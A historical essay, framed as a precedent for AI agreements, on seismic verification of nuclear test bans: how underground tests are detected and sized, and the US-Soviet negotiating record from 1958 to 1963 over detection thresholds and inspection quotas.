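# Nuclear test-ban verification and the decoupling dispute as a precedent for AI agreements

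## How underground tests are detected, and what "moving the goalposts" means

A nuclear test ban is an agreement between states to stop setting off nuclear explosions, either altogether or only in certain places or above a certain size. Governments began to discuss one in the 1950s, when the public had become worried about fallout from tests in the open air. In 1954 debris from Bravo, a 15-megaton American test, contaminated a Japanese fishing boat; one man died and several others fell seriously ill. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all tests in 1958, but in 1963 they settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal. Testing then moved underground, and Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, or about one a week.

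Underground tests stayed legal partly because many people in 1963 thought that cheating couldn't be reliably detected. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, each country in test-ban negotiations usually assumes that the others would cheat if they were confident enough of not being caught. A government that reasons this way wants to know how large a test a rival could hide. For underground tests, the answer comes mostly from seismology, the study of earthquakes and the waves that travel through the Earth.

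### Why the evidence is seismic

An explosion in the air produces sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris, all of which travel far. An explosion in the sea sends sound a long way through the water. Deep burial removes nearly all of these signals. On 19 September 1957 the United States fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device, under the Nevada Test Site. It was the first underground nuclear explosion whose radioactive products all stayed in the ground. (A kiloton, or kt, is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT; the Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kt.) When Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to study how to police a ban, they agreed that seismic waves were the only means of detecting a test buried that deep.

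Besides using seismology, states photograph test sites from satellites, sample the air from aircraft for leaked radioactivity, intercept messages and question defectors. The Office of Technology Assessment treats all of these as supplements to seismology. They tend to work only in places already being watched, whereas every underground explosion shakes the ground.

The shaking travels as several kinds of wave. The fastest is the P-wave (P for primary, because it arrives first), a pulse of compression that crosses the Earth's deep interior much as sound crosses air. S-waves are slower and move the rock at right angles to their direction of travel. Surface waves travel along the Earth's surface and have a much lower frequency. Far from the source, a typical surface wave takes about 20 seconds to complete one cycle, while a P-wave takes between 0.2 and 2 seconds.

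### From a signal to a suspect

Richards and Zavales divide monitoring into four steps: detection, location, identification and the estimation of yield.

Detection means noticing that something has happened. Modern seismometers can pick up very small motions, so the limit on detection is background noise, the constant movement of the ground caused by wind, ocean waves and traffic. Seismologists detect fainter signals by choosing quiet sites, adding stations, and combining the recordings from groups of instruments called arrays.

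A P-wave reaches different stations at different times, and with enough arrival times analysts can calculate where it started. They must first decide which signals on different records came from the same event, which can be difficult. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American tests, announced that no station more than 400 km away had detected Rainier. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 km, based on a record from Alaska. Richards and Zavales point out that this record contains many arrivals of about the same strength within a single day. About ten earthquakes a day worldwide send out waves comparable to Rainier's.

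Wave speeds also differ from region to region, which can cause large errors in a calculated position. In December 1961 the United States fired Gnome, a 3 kt device, in salt about 350 metres beneath New Mexico. Seismologists calculated its depth as about 130 km, far deeper than anyone could drill, so the rules then under discussion would have classed it as an earthquake. Analysts can correct for such errors in regions they have calibrated with events of known position, but they are much less certain about other regions.

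Identification means telling whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake, and much of the test-ban dispute was about this step. The Office of Technology Assessment found that more than 90 per cent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were either too deep or in too implausible a place to be nuclear tests. Analysts distinguish the rest by the waves they produce. An explosion pushes outward on the rock equally in all directions and sends out strong compressional waves (P-waves). An earthquake happens when two blocks of crust slip past each other along a fault, and it generates much larger surface waves than an explosion with P-waves of the same strength. Seismologists therefore compare two magnitudes for each event, one measured from waves through the Earth's interior (mb) and one from surface waves (Ms). In Nevada data from 1971, the surface waves of earthquakes were on average more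 than six times larger than those of explosions with the same mb.

The 1958 delegates did not have this method. They relied on the direction of the first jolt, which should be upward at every distant station after an explosion and downward at some after an earthquake. This sign proved unreliable because a P-wave often emerges from the noise so gradually that nobody can tell which way the trace moved first.

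Besides earthquakes, chemical blasts in mines and quarries can be mistaken for nuclear tests, because they are also explosions and produce similar signals. Industrial blasts between 1 and 10 kt happen less than once a year, so the confusion mainly concerns very small nuclear tests, or larger ones that a tester has muffled.

### Magnitude and yield

Seismologists express the size of an event as a magnitude. To calculate the body-wave magnitude, mb, they take the largest swing in the first few seconds of the P-wave, divide it by the time the swing lasts, take the base-ten logarithm, and add a correction for the station's distance from the source. They then average the results from many stations. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold change in the wave's amplitude.

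Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. According to Richards and Zavales, about 7,500 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur each year, or about twenty a day. Each step down the magnitude scale adds many more, and analysts have to distinguish a small test from these. They therefore have much more work to do under a ban that covers very small explosions than under one that covers only large ones, even if their instruments can detect both.

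Yield, the energy that the explosion released, comes from magnitude by way of a formula that seismologists fit to past explosions of known size. For Balapan, an area of the main Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, a study of 1992 reported

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a 1 kt explosion has a magnitude of 4.45. The logarithm of 10 is 1, which gives a 10 kt explosion a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 = 5.20. To go the other way, analysts subtract 4.45 from the magnitude, divide by 0.75, and raise ten to the result. A magnitude of 4.75 comes out at about 2.5 kt.

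Because the factor is 0.75, ten times the yield makes the wave only about 5.6 times larger, so small errors in magnitude grow when analysts convert them into kilotons. An error of less than a quarter of a magnitude unit is enough to double or halve the estimated yield.

The formula also holds for only one place. In the wet volcanic rock of the Nevada Test Site, a 10 kt explosion has a magnitude of about 4.7 instead of 5.2, largely because the hot upper mantle under Nevada absorbs much of the wave. Analysts who apply a Nevada formula elsewhere can badly misjudge the yield. In 1965 the United States fired an 80 kt device, Longshot, on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kt (van der Vink and Paine 1993, *The Politics of Verification*).

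All these figures assume a tamped explosion, one in close contact with the surrounding rock, which gives the strongest signal. The evasion method at the centre of the dispute is decoupling, in which the tester fires the device in an underground cavity so large that the surrounding rock springs back without breaking, and much less of the energy becomes seismic waves. The decoupling factor is the ratio of a tamped explosion's signal to that of a decoupled explosion of the same yield.

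### Three treaties

Three agreements mark the stages of the argument:

- 1963, the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October.
- 1974, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It caps underground weapons tests at 150 kt. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on 3 July 1974, but it entered into force only in December 1990.
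- 1996, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT). It forbids all nuclear explosions. The United Nations adopted the text in September 1996, and the treaty has not entered into force.

Verifying a total ban is a different seismological task from verifying a cap on the size of tests. Under the Threshold Treaty, both sides announced their tests and held them at known sites, so seismologists had to estimate how large each explosion was. Under a total ban, inspectors must find and identify a secret test that could happen anywhere. *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Schmalberger, 1991), a guide that the UN's disarmament research institute published for diplomats, draws this contrast and concludes that verifying the cap did little to prepare for verifying the ban.

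### How much proof is enough

Every network has some yield below which it cannot monitor explosions with confidence, so a total ban requires governments to accept the chance that someone will get away with a very small one. The Office of Technology Assessment says that whether to accept this risk is a political question, because nobody can call a treaty verifiable or unverifiable without judging how much a missed violation would matter and what the treaty is worth. Adequate verification therefore means enough confidence in catching violations for a government to sign.

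People can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same seismology. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* calls a verifiable comprehensive ban "a contradiction in terms" because no technology can give absolute assurance that very small illicit explosions have not occurred. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, argued that seismic networks could monitor a total ban even against a state that took extreme measures to hide its tests. No network will ever give absolute assurance. Still, a critic who demands it from the start and keeps demanding it has not changed position, and the dispute with that critic is over whether the demand is reasonable.

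Sceptics of a test ban face a different complaint, that they kept changing what would satisfy them, so no advance in seismology could ever have been enough. Van der Vink and Paine make a strong version of it. They argue that opponents within the US government misrepresented the uncertainties of monitoring and then presented them as a fatal flaw, while the real obstacle was that several administrations did not want to stop developing new warheads. Schmalberger says more mildly that the verification issue can hide a lack of political will. The same complaint now appears as a warning about AI agreements.

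Some of these witnesses were connected. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, Richards and Sykes sat on its advisory panel, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had arranged for seismic stations near the Soviet test site. These ties don't make them wrong about the seismology, but they do make their agreement about the sceptics' motives weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected people would be.

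Moving the goalposts means raising the standard of proof, or replacing one objection with another, after the other side has met the earlier one. Two situations that are more innocent look much the same to the other delegation, because in each it is told that last year's offer is no longer enough.

One kind of change is a revised estimate in response to new data. In October 1958 the United States fired a series of underground tests in Nevada, Hardtack II. From the records, American officials concluded that the control network the Geneva experts had just recommended would reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kt, not the 5 kt the experts had expected. They said that holding to 5 kt would take many more stations. The target stayed the same, but the estimate of the effort needed to reach it rose. Much of the American pessimism of 1959 later turned out to be mistaken, but that alone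 does not make the revision a manoeuvre.

Moving the goalposts can also mean raising a new objection that is technically sound. Decoupling entered the talks this way in 1959, when Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated how much a large cavity might weaken the seismic signal. Soviet delegates intensely disliked the theory. After several meetings they conceded that it was valid on paper but insisted that nobody had shown it to work in practice. Such an objection may well come from people who want no treaty at all, but it still needs an answer.

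The dispute over the 150 kt cap looks like the best example of a standard that rose after the other side had met it. Seismologists in the 1970s could measure Soviet yields to within a factor of two, so 95 per cent of the measurements of a 150 kt explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kt. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted this accuracy as adequate. The Reagan administration rejected it, although van der Vink and Paine argue that the true accuracy was much better by then. The charge of moving the goalposts still needs some care, because the officials who rejected this accuracy were not the ones who had accepted it, and they gave a military reason. They said Soviet warheads had become smaller since 1974, so Soviet designers could now learn more from a test somewhat over the limit.

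Each later section sorts its episodes by this distinction, based on whether anyone had stated a standard beforehand, whether the other side then met it, and whether new data or a new argument arrived in between. Motive doesn't matter here, since a person with a bad motive can make a good argument. If a sceptic never said what would be enough, the charge of moving the goalposts is hard to prove or refute.

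## The negotiating record, 1958 to 1963

In the mid-1950s the Soviet Union wanted governments to stop testing first and arrange the controls afterwards, while the United States wanted the controls first. At disarmament talks in London in 1957 the Soviet delegates accepted the idea of control posts on Soviet, American and British territory. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a large test series, and an American series was due to start within weeks. President Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a gimmick, but on 8 April he proposed that technical experts from the two sides meet.

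James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, had already asked a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe whether the United States could monitor a ban. In April the panel reported that 24 stations inside the Soviet Union and mobile inspection teams could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. It also advised that a ban carried small risks for the United States and large political advantages. Its only data on underground explosions came from the Rainier test. Edward Teller, a physicist who promoted the development of new weapons, complained that the panel had ignored deliberate cheating. Richards and Zavales add that the panel had no diplomats or political scientists, although it was judging political consequences as well as seismic detection.

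Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first rejected a technical meeting because he regarded a test ban as a political matter. Eisenhower wrote to him on 28 April that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries" to carrying out political decisions, and Khrushchev accepted in May. Soviet officials took that phrase to mean that the experts would settle the details of a treaty that was sure to follow, whereas the Americans wanted the experts to find out whether a treaty was feasible. So the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, alongside its chairman, the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, while the Americans sent scientists and three fairly junior State Department observers. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the American team reflected the split in Washington, with one opponent of a ban, one moderate supporter and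 a neutral chairman, James Fisk.

### Five kilotons

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Its members agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and the sea. Underground tests were much harder, because analysts relied on the direction of the first jolt and needed a clear reading of it from about five stations. Those stations had to be closer together for smaller explosions.

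Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up the sound of atmospheric tests, and wanted to leave underground tests to the world's existing earthquake observatories. The Western delegates objected that anyone at a station could swap a few wires to reverse the recorded direction of the jolt and make an explosion look like an earthquake. Two American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter (the brother of Albert Latter, who devised the decoupling theory), calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of 1 kt and above would take about 650 stations. Fedorov said his government would not accept such a system.

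William Penney, who led the British delegation, then suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with an array of about ten seismographs, and about ten ships. He believed this network would identify 90 per cent of events of 5 kt and above, but only a small percentage of those near 1 kt. The conference recommended a similar network, which became known as the Geneva system. The experts expected it to leave between 20 (the Soviet estimate) and 100 (the American estimate) events a year of 5 kt or more unidentified, and those would need inspection on the ground.

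The Soviet delegates made substantial concessions to get this result. Scoville's insider account *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, later released by the CIA, lists three political concessions. The delegates accepted 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet soil, each with a staff of 30 or more. They agreed to allow air sampling over their territory by Soviet planes with foreign observers on board. They also accepted the principle that inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious event, after putting off any written statement of it for most of the conference.

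Many American delegates had come to Geneva suspecting that the Soviet Union wanted a weak network so that it could keep testing in secret. Scoville reports that all the Western representatives he discussed this with changed their minds. One of his reasons is that the Soviet delegates had insisted on designing the network for 1 kt, and the Western side proposed 5 kt instead. A government planning to cheat should have welcomed the less sensitive system. This argument is slightly weakened by the fact that the Soviet delegates gave up nothing by asking for 1 kt while proposing a network of about 100 posts that could not achieve it. But they did give something up in their later concessions, and Scoville was not writing to support the Soviet position.

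The experts at the conference discussed some forms of deliberate evasion, although Teller and other critics said they never did. Scoville describes long arguments over whether a tester could shield a bomb so that it gave off no radio signal, and the Western delegates rejected using existing observatories because the host country could falsify their records. But the experts did not discuss how a tester might weaken the seismic signal itself, the question that later mattered most.

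Before the conference, Senator Hubert Humphrey's disarmament committee had asked 31 American seismologists how they would hide an underground test. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (1958) collected some of their answers: wiring the bomb to a seismograph so that it goes off during a large earthquake, firing it next to a working mine, or burying it in dry, porous ground or polar ice that carries waves badly. The Americans could have raised such methods at Geneva, which would have given the Soviet side less reason to feel ambushed when decoupling came up a year later.

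The conference also failed to settle which events could be inspected and what level of detection governments required. Western delegates wanted every unidentified event to be open to inspection, while the Soviet delegates wanted the control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. The experts called their system "workable and effective", but they had described what a network could do, and no government had announced that 90 per cent at 5 kt was the level it required. The Soviet side afterwards treated the experts' conclusions as an agreement already reached, whereas the Americans treated them as an estimate.

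### The Hardtack II data

On 22 August Eisenhower offered to open treaty negotiations on 31 October and to stop testing for a year from that date. Khrushchev accepted the date, and all three nuclear powers tested heavily in the weeks before it. The American series, Hardtack II, supplied the first new underground data since Rainier. Barth counts seven underground shots in it, and Richards and Zavales count eight. Neither explains the number, but the difference matters little because few of the shots left useful seismic records. Barth says five produced significant waves, and Richards and Zavales say only two, Logan (5 kt) and Blanca (19 kt, or 22 kt in Barth's account), were good enough for judging the Geneva system.

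When the talks resumed on 5 January 1959, the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, gave Tsarapkin the revised estimate of 20 kt, up from 5 kt. The Americans had two main reasons for the change. They now thought they had overestimated Rainier's magnitude, because the seven best stations near it had given unusually strong readings, and they lowered it from 4.25 to 4.06. If a given yield produces a weaker signal, more earthquakes can be confused with it. The Americans had also found that an analyst can trust the direction of the first jolt only if it is at least three times as strong as the background noise, rather than twice.

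These corrections were modest. The change to Rainier's magnitude was about half the Americans' own margin of error (0.4 either way). But the corrections had a very large effect on the forecasts. Carl Romney, a seismologist working for the US Air Force, told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year, not 20 to 100, would be indistinguishable from a 5 kt explosion, and that 100 to 500 of these would be in the Soviet Union and China.

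Richards and Zavales checked this estimate against later knowledge and found every step too pessimistic. Romney thought that about 20,000 earthquakes a year reached magnitude 4, but the modern count is about 7,500. He thought that a network like Penney's would reliably detect events only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, but a less dense modern network reaches 3 to 3.5. He equated magnitude 4.75 with a 19 kt explosion, but in Nevada rock it was later found to correspond to about 10 kt. By the early 1970s, the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that could be mistaken for explosions was close to zero.

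Some of that last gap is not Romney's fault, because seismologists got the number down to zero largely by comparing body waves with surface waves, a method they worked out only in the 1960s. But the officials who used his estimate made it sound much firmer than two usable explosions could justify.

The Soviet delegates refused for months to look at the data, because the Americans had not used the type of seismograph that the experts had specified. They were also angry about decoupling, which the Americans brought up in the same weeks. In April Eisenhower, who wanted some kind of agreement, proposed banning only the tests that everyone agreed they could police, those in the oceans and in the atmosphere up to 50 km. Khrushchev rejected this and said that the Americans would go on testing underground and in space, but he accepted a very similar ban four years later.

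### The quarrel over the data

In November 1959 the Soviet government finally sent its seismologists to discuss the new evidence. The meeting, Technical Working Group 2, lasted into December, and Barth reconstructs it from the verbatim records. The Americans had instructions to update the detection estimates, look for improvements to the network, and agree on criteria for identifying earthquakes and for choosing which events to inspect. Fedorov had come to protect the 1958 conclusions, which he thought could quickly become the basis for a treaty.

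The delegates first argued over the seismograph. The Americans had recorded Hardtack II on Benioff seismographs, which they regarded as the best available for this kind of wave. The Soviet specialist Ivan Pasechnik said that the Benioff distorted the signals. Fisk replied that no existing instrument, Soviet ones included, met the 1958 specification, and Brown added that the standard Soviet seismograph was worse. Other Americans tried to show that the Benioff did meet the specification, which seems to contradict Fisk. Fedorov answered that people might interpret the Bible in many ways, but the 1958 report could be read in only one.

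The Soviet objection was weak on seismological grounds, because the Americans had already reported a trial on small chemical explosions in which their seismographs did better than equipment of the Geneva type. It makes more sense as a complaint that the Americans were reopening an agreement the Soviets considered settled.

The Soviet side had a better case in the dispute over which stations' readings to average into an explosion's magnitude. A layer in the Earth's upper mantle scatters the waves that return to the surface roughly 1,000 to 2,000 km from the source, so stations in this "shadow zone" record weak signals or none. Yurii Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, wanted to leave out these stations and also two in southern California, Woody and Barrett, whose readings were far lower than the rest. Romney insisted on using all the readings. The American mathematician John Tukey said that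 almost any other statistician would look very oddly at a colleague who discarded data as Riznichenko had. Blanca's magnitude was 4.8 with all the readings and 5.1 with the Soviet selection.

Both had a point. Tukey was right that removing low readings raises the average. But the shadow zone has a physical cause, and a seismologist who ignores it will rate every explosion too low. Richards and Zavales regard this part of the Soviet criticism as substantial, and they add that fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded Blanca and Logan had calibrated instruments good enough to measure magnitude.

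The choice of readings determined the formula that linked the yield Y to the magnitude M. The two delegations fitted these lines to the same few explosions:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + 2/3 log Y

For a 1 kt explosion the American formula gives magnitude 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. The difference of 0.55 means that the Soviet seismologists expected the wave to be about three and a half times larger.

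This changes how many earthquakes a monitoring network has to deal with. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become about ten times more numerous with each one-unit drop in magnitude. American estimates for the Soviet Union at the time fit this, with 100 shallow earthquakes a year above 4.75 and 600 above 4.0. A gap of 0.55 therefore multiplies the number of earthquakes by about 3.5. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were at least as strong as a 1 kt explosion. Dividing by 3.5 gives a little over 7,000, close to the first Soviet figure of 7,400. The Soviet delegates cut this to 3,000 in their final report. The two formulas can't account for that further cut, and Barth doesn't give its derivation. It may have come from a separate quarrel over which of three magnitude scales to use. The scales did not quite agree, and Riznichenko hinted that the Americans had picked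 the one with the lowest readings.

The experts of 1958 had estimated 10,000 a year, so each side had moved away from the agreed number in the direction that suited its government. Later measurements allow a rough check. In 1981, seismologists reported a formula for the wet volcanic rock of Nevada that gives a 1 kt explosion magnitude 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two delegations' figures. Based on the modern count of 7,500 earthquakes a year above magnitude 4, about 9,000 a year are at least that large, close to the 1958 estimate. At Balapan, in the Soviet Union, a 1 kt explosion has magnitude 4.45, and about 2,700 earthquakes a year are at least that large, close to the final Soviet figure. The Soviet seismologists deserve little credit for this, because they were arguing from Nevada explosions and their country had not yet tested a nuclear device underground. Still, the network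 would mainly have monitored the Soviet Union, and the Soviet figure was more accurate for at least one part of that country.

Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. No Soviet scientist defended the Benioff, and no American criticised it. Yet the Americans disagreed sharply among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. Bethe, who wanted one, presented the decoupling theory alongside Albert Latter, who did not.

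Barth found no evidence that governments had told the scientists what to find. The American instructions contained no request to stress disagreement, and nothing in the official records suggests that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. Those records are transcripts of meetings, however, and could hardly reveal a private order from Moscow. The evidence is better on the American side, where Bethe's conduct in particular is hard to explain as obstruction. Sincere people had very few data points and considerable freedom in handling them, and they trusted their own colleagues' handling more than the other side's.

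The group could not agree on a joint conclusion, so each delegation attached its own. The delegations also disagreed about when inspections should be allowed. The Soviet side wanted to allow them only when an event showed positive signs of being an explosion, and the Western side answered that seismologists knew of no such signs. According to the Soviet side, the Western criteria would have opened most recorded events to inspection.

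### A threshold, and how many inspections

On 11 February 1960 the United States tried to get around the problem of small explosions by proposing a limited ban. It would cover tests in the atmosphere, under water, and underground above seismic magnitude 4.75, which the Americans took to be about 20 kt in Nevada rock. They would accept a fixed quota of inspections for unidentified events above that threshold, probably 30 per cent of them, or about twenty a year in the Soviet Union. Joint research would then bring the threshold down. In these years the United States came no closer than this to stating how much verification would be enough.

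The Soviet delegate, Tsarapkin, at first rejected a partial treaty, but on 19 March he accepted the magnitude threshold and the joint research on condition that there be a moratorium on all tests below magnitude 4.75. He did not name a quota of inspections.

Neither side knew how unequal the threshold was. Because the same yield gives a stronger signal at the main Soviet site than in Nevada, the rule would have stopped Soviet tests there above about 2.5 kt but American ones only above about 10 kt. There had already been a hint of this on 3 March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia. Soviet scientists reported that the waves were as strong as those of a 5 kt explosion under Rainier's conditions. Richards and Zavales think the claim is about right. Albert Latter did not accept it at the time because the Russians had supplied no confirming details. The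 Americans were right to ask for details, but they missed evidence that Soviet tests would be easier to detect than their own.

By 1961 the argument had narrowed to the number of inspections a year on Soviet territory.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | about 20 | no number |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| March 1962 | 12 to 20 | none |
| August 1962 | fewer than 12 | none |
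| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |

The number of inspections the United States asked for fell mainly because American estimates of Soviet earthquakes fell. The old estimates were extrapolations from the records of 1932 and 1936. Research under Project Vela, the US programme on detecting tests, lowered the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), which draws on the negotiating records and interviews with most of the American participants, reports that officials had expected 60 to 100 unidentified events a year above the threshold in the Soviet Union and now expected 10 to 15. With a quota of 12 to 20 inspections, the Americans could have visited nearly all of them.

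In March 1962 the Americans dropped the threshold and again sought a complete ban, which brought smaller events into the count. They then expected 50 to 75 unidentified events of all sizes a year in the Soviet Union, most of them around the Kamchatka Peninsula. Eight to ten inspections would have covered a tenth to a fifth of these, compared with the 30 per cent they had asked for in 1960. They had also stopped asking for internationally staffed control posts on Soviet soil. Over these two years, the United States lowered its demands as its data improved.

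The Soviet position moved the other way for a time, away from international control. In 1959 Fedorov had defended the Geneva system as settled, and in the spring of 1961 his government was still offering three inspections a year. On 28 November 1961 it withdrew the offer and proposed a ban in the air, in space and under water, with an unpoliced moratorium underground until the two sides could agree on controls. When talks resumed in March 1962 in the new Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, Soviet delegates said that each country's own instruments were enough to verify a complete ban and no international system was necessary.

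The Soviets did have some evidence. Western stations promptly detected a Soviet underground test in February 1962 and a French one in the Sahara that May. But American experts estimated the yields at 40 to 50 kt and 30 to 50 kt, respectively, and the dispute was about much smaller explosions. By the test used for the Americans, the Soviets had retreated from an earlier offer without new data that could justify it.

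In between, the Soviet Union had broken the moratorium on testing. On 1 September 1961 it began a series of about fifty explosions in three months, including a 58-megaton bomb, the largest ever detonated. The scale of the series showed that the Soviet Union had been preparing for a long time. Bethe, until then a leading advocate of a ban, said in January 1962 that it was no longer a desirable goal. The episode is often taken as proof of Soviet bad faith. It also bears out Scoville's 1958 prediction that the Soviet Union would sooner abandon a moratorium openly than risk being caught in a secret test. During the moratorium it had prepared to resume testing but had not hidden any explosions. Afterwards, American negotiators refused to consider another moratorium without verification.

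### The espionage argument

Over the five years, the Soviet Union gave much the same reason for resisting inspections, which was that inspectors would spy. At Geneva in 1958, Soviet delegates had resisted sampling flights and radio-based detection, apparently for this reason, and Scoville accepted that their concern was real. Western negotiators replied that a year's inspections would cover a tiny part of the country. Under the 1961 draft treaty, an inspection would normally have covered 200 square kilometres, so even twenty a year would have covered 4,000 of some 22 million, or about one part in 5,600.

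Area is a poor measure of the worry, though. The Soviet Union kept its military sites far more secret than the United States did, so equal quotas would have put more Soviet secrets at risk. American officials also valued access for its own sake. Air & Space Forces Magazine listed the opening of Russia to international inspection first among the advantages the West saw in a ban. In May 1960 the Secretary of State, Christian Herter, was horrified to learn of a Defense Department study of the 21 control posts the United States wanted on Soviet territory. The planners had assumed that Americans would build large airfields there and hire icebreakers to bring in supplies, at a cost of $1 billion to $5 billion. Officials declared the study invalid a few weeks later, but it would have confirmed the suspicions of any Soviet intelligence officer who saw it.

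Agreed procedures could have resolved much of this concern about espionage. In December 1962 Khrushchev asked that inspectors carry no cameras and fly in Soviet aircraft with Soviet crews and screened windows. President Kennedy said he would accept reasonable precautions and personally pledged not to use inspections to gather other information. American negotiators later offered to let the Soviet Union exclude sensitive defence installations, provided there was some remedy if it abused the privilege. By then espionage was no longer what was holding up the talks.

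### Seven against three

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted an agreement. In a private letter of 19 December, Khrushchev accepted two or three inspections a year. He wrote that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister on 30 October that two to four would be enough. Dean denied this and said the only figure he had mentioned was eight to ten.

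Jacobson and Stein suggest another source for the misunderstanding. In late October Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had met Fedorov privately in Washington and told him he was confident that the United States would reduce its demand, until then at least twelve inspections, if the Soviet Union would again accept a small number. He did not mean that the United States would accept three. Khrushchev later told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer three on the understanding that this would settle the matter, and that he felt betrayed when it did not.

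The record doesn't support Moscow's impression that the Americans raised their standard as soon as the Soviets met it. Nobody has produced an American statement that three inspections would be enough, and the number the Americans asked for was falling throughout. But the denials come from American participants, and there is no neutral transcript of the Wiesner conversation. If Khrushchev had risked his standing with his colleagues to make an offer he believed the Americans had invited, his anger was reasonable even if he was mistaken.

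Talks in Washington and New York in January 1963 took up the details. Accounts of their failure often mention "seven against three" but differ on what the two sides were counting. Jacobson and Stein, drawing on the participants' reports to the Eighteen-Nation Committee, clearly state that the numbers referred to unmanned stations. These "black boxes" were sealed automatic seismographs that would stand on Soviet soil and supplement the national networks. American and Soviet scientists had suggested them together at a conference in London the previous September. The Americans first asked for ten and then said that they might manage with seven, but the Soviet side would not go above three. Richards and Zavales give the same reading.

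In January the Americans were asking for eight to ten inspections, though they hinted that they might come down somewhat, and the Soviets were offering two to three. The confusion is understandable because the Soviet number for both was three. In an interview with ADST, an oral-history archive of American diplomats, James Goodby, who worked on the talks for the State Department, also remembered the official American figure as seven or eight. He thought that five might have been possible but doubted that three ever was, because the Senate would not have ratified a treaty on those terms.

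The two sides probably differed over more than a few inspections. The Americans wanted to know who would choose which event to inspect, how large an area the team could search, and what instruments it could bring. Goodby says that good answers would have given them more flexibility on the number. The Soviet negotiators refused to discuss any of this until the Americans accepted two or three inspections, and said that the technical questions were a way of putting off a treaty. They ended the talks on 31 January.

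It was also unclear what an inspection could find. Swedish scientists thought the chances of recovering radioactive debris from a deep explosion were small, and Jacobson and Stein report that American scientists increasingly agreed. Without debris, an inspection would not have proved much. Its value lay in deterring cheating, and nobody could calculate whether eight visits a year would do that and three would not.

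### The treaty of 1963

Opposition in Congress was growing. Craig Hosmer, a Republican congressman from California, led a party committee that opposed the negotiations, and Teller wrote a paper for it arguing that the Soviet terms amounted to another unpoliced moratorium. In March 1963 Romney testified that the network then under consideration would detect most tests down to 1 kt in granite, 2 to 6 kt in tuff (the volcanic rock of Nevada) and 20 kt in alluvium, a loose sediment that muffles explosions. The hard-rock threshold was lower than the 5 kt the experts gave in 1958, but their figure was for identifying explosions, not just detecting them. Romney also said that decoupling could weaken a signal by a factor of 200.

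Part of the objection had by then shifted from seismology to the military value of very small tests. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, had told a Senate subcommittee in 1962 that the Soviet Union could test devices of two or three kilotons in alluvium with some confidence of escaping detection, and that these tests would let it study most of the important principles of weapon design. This argument leads towards a standard that no network could meet. But the American government was not negotiating on that standard, since Nitze's own administration had just offered the Soviet Union a complete ban.

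The Americans proposed two draft treaties on 27 August 1962. One was a complete ban with inspections. The other covered only the atmosphere, space and the sea, and needed no international controls. The Soviet delegates refused both, the second because it left underground testing legal. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban in those three environments, and for the first time he did not ask for an underground moratorium as well.

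Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow with instructions to try for a complete ban and to settle for a partial one if he had to. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the party, asked to meet his Soviet counterparts and learned that they were all out of town or otherwise unavailable. Harriman gave up the complete ban within days. The negotiators initialled the limited treaty on 25 July, ten days after they started. It closely followed the American draft of the year before and has no verification provisions, because each side assumed it could watch the other with its own instruments.

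The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for four safeguards before they would endorse it: a large programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, and better means of detecting violations. Kennedy agreed. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had favoured a ban and later wrote that the safeguards were a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament.

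## The theory of decoupling

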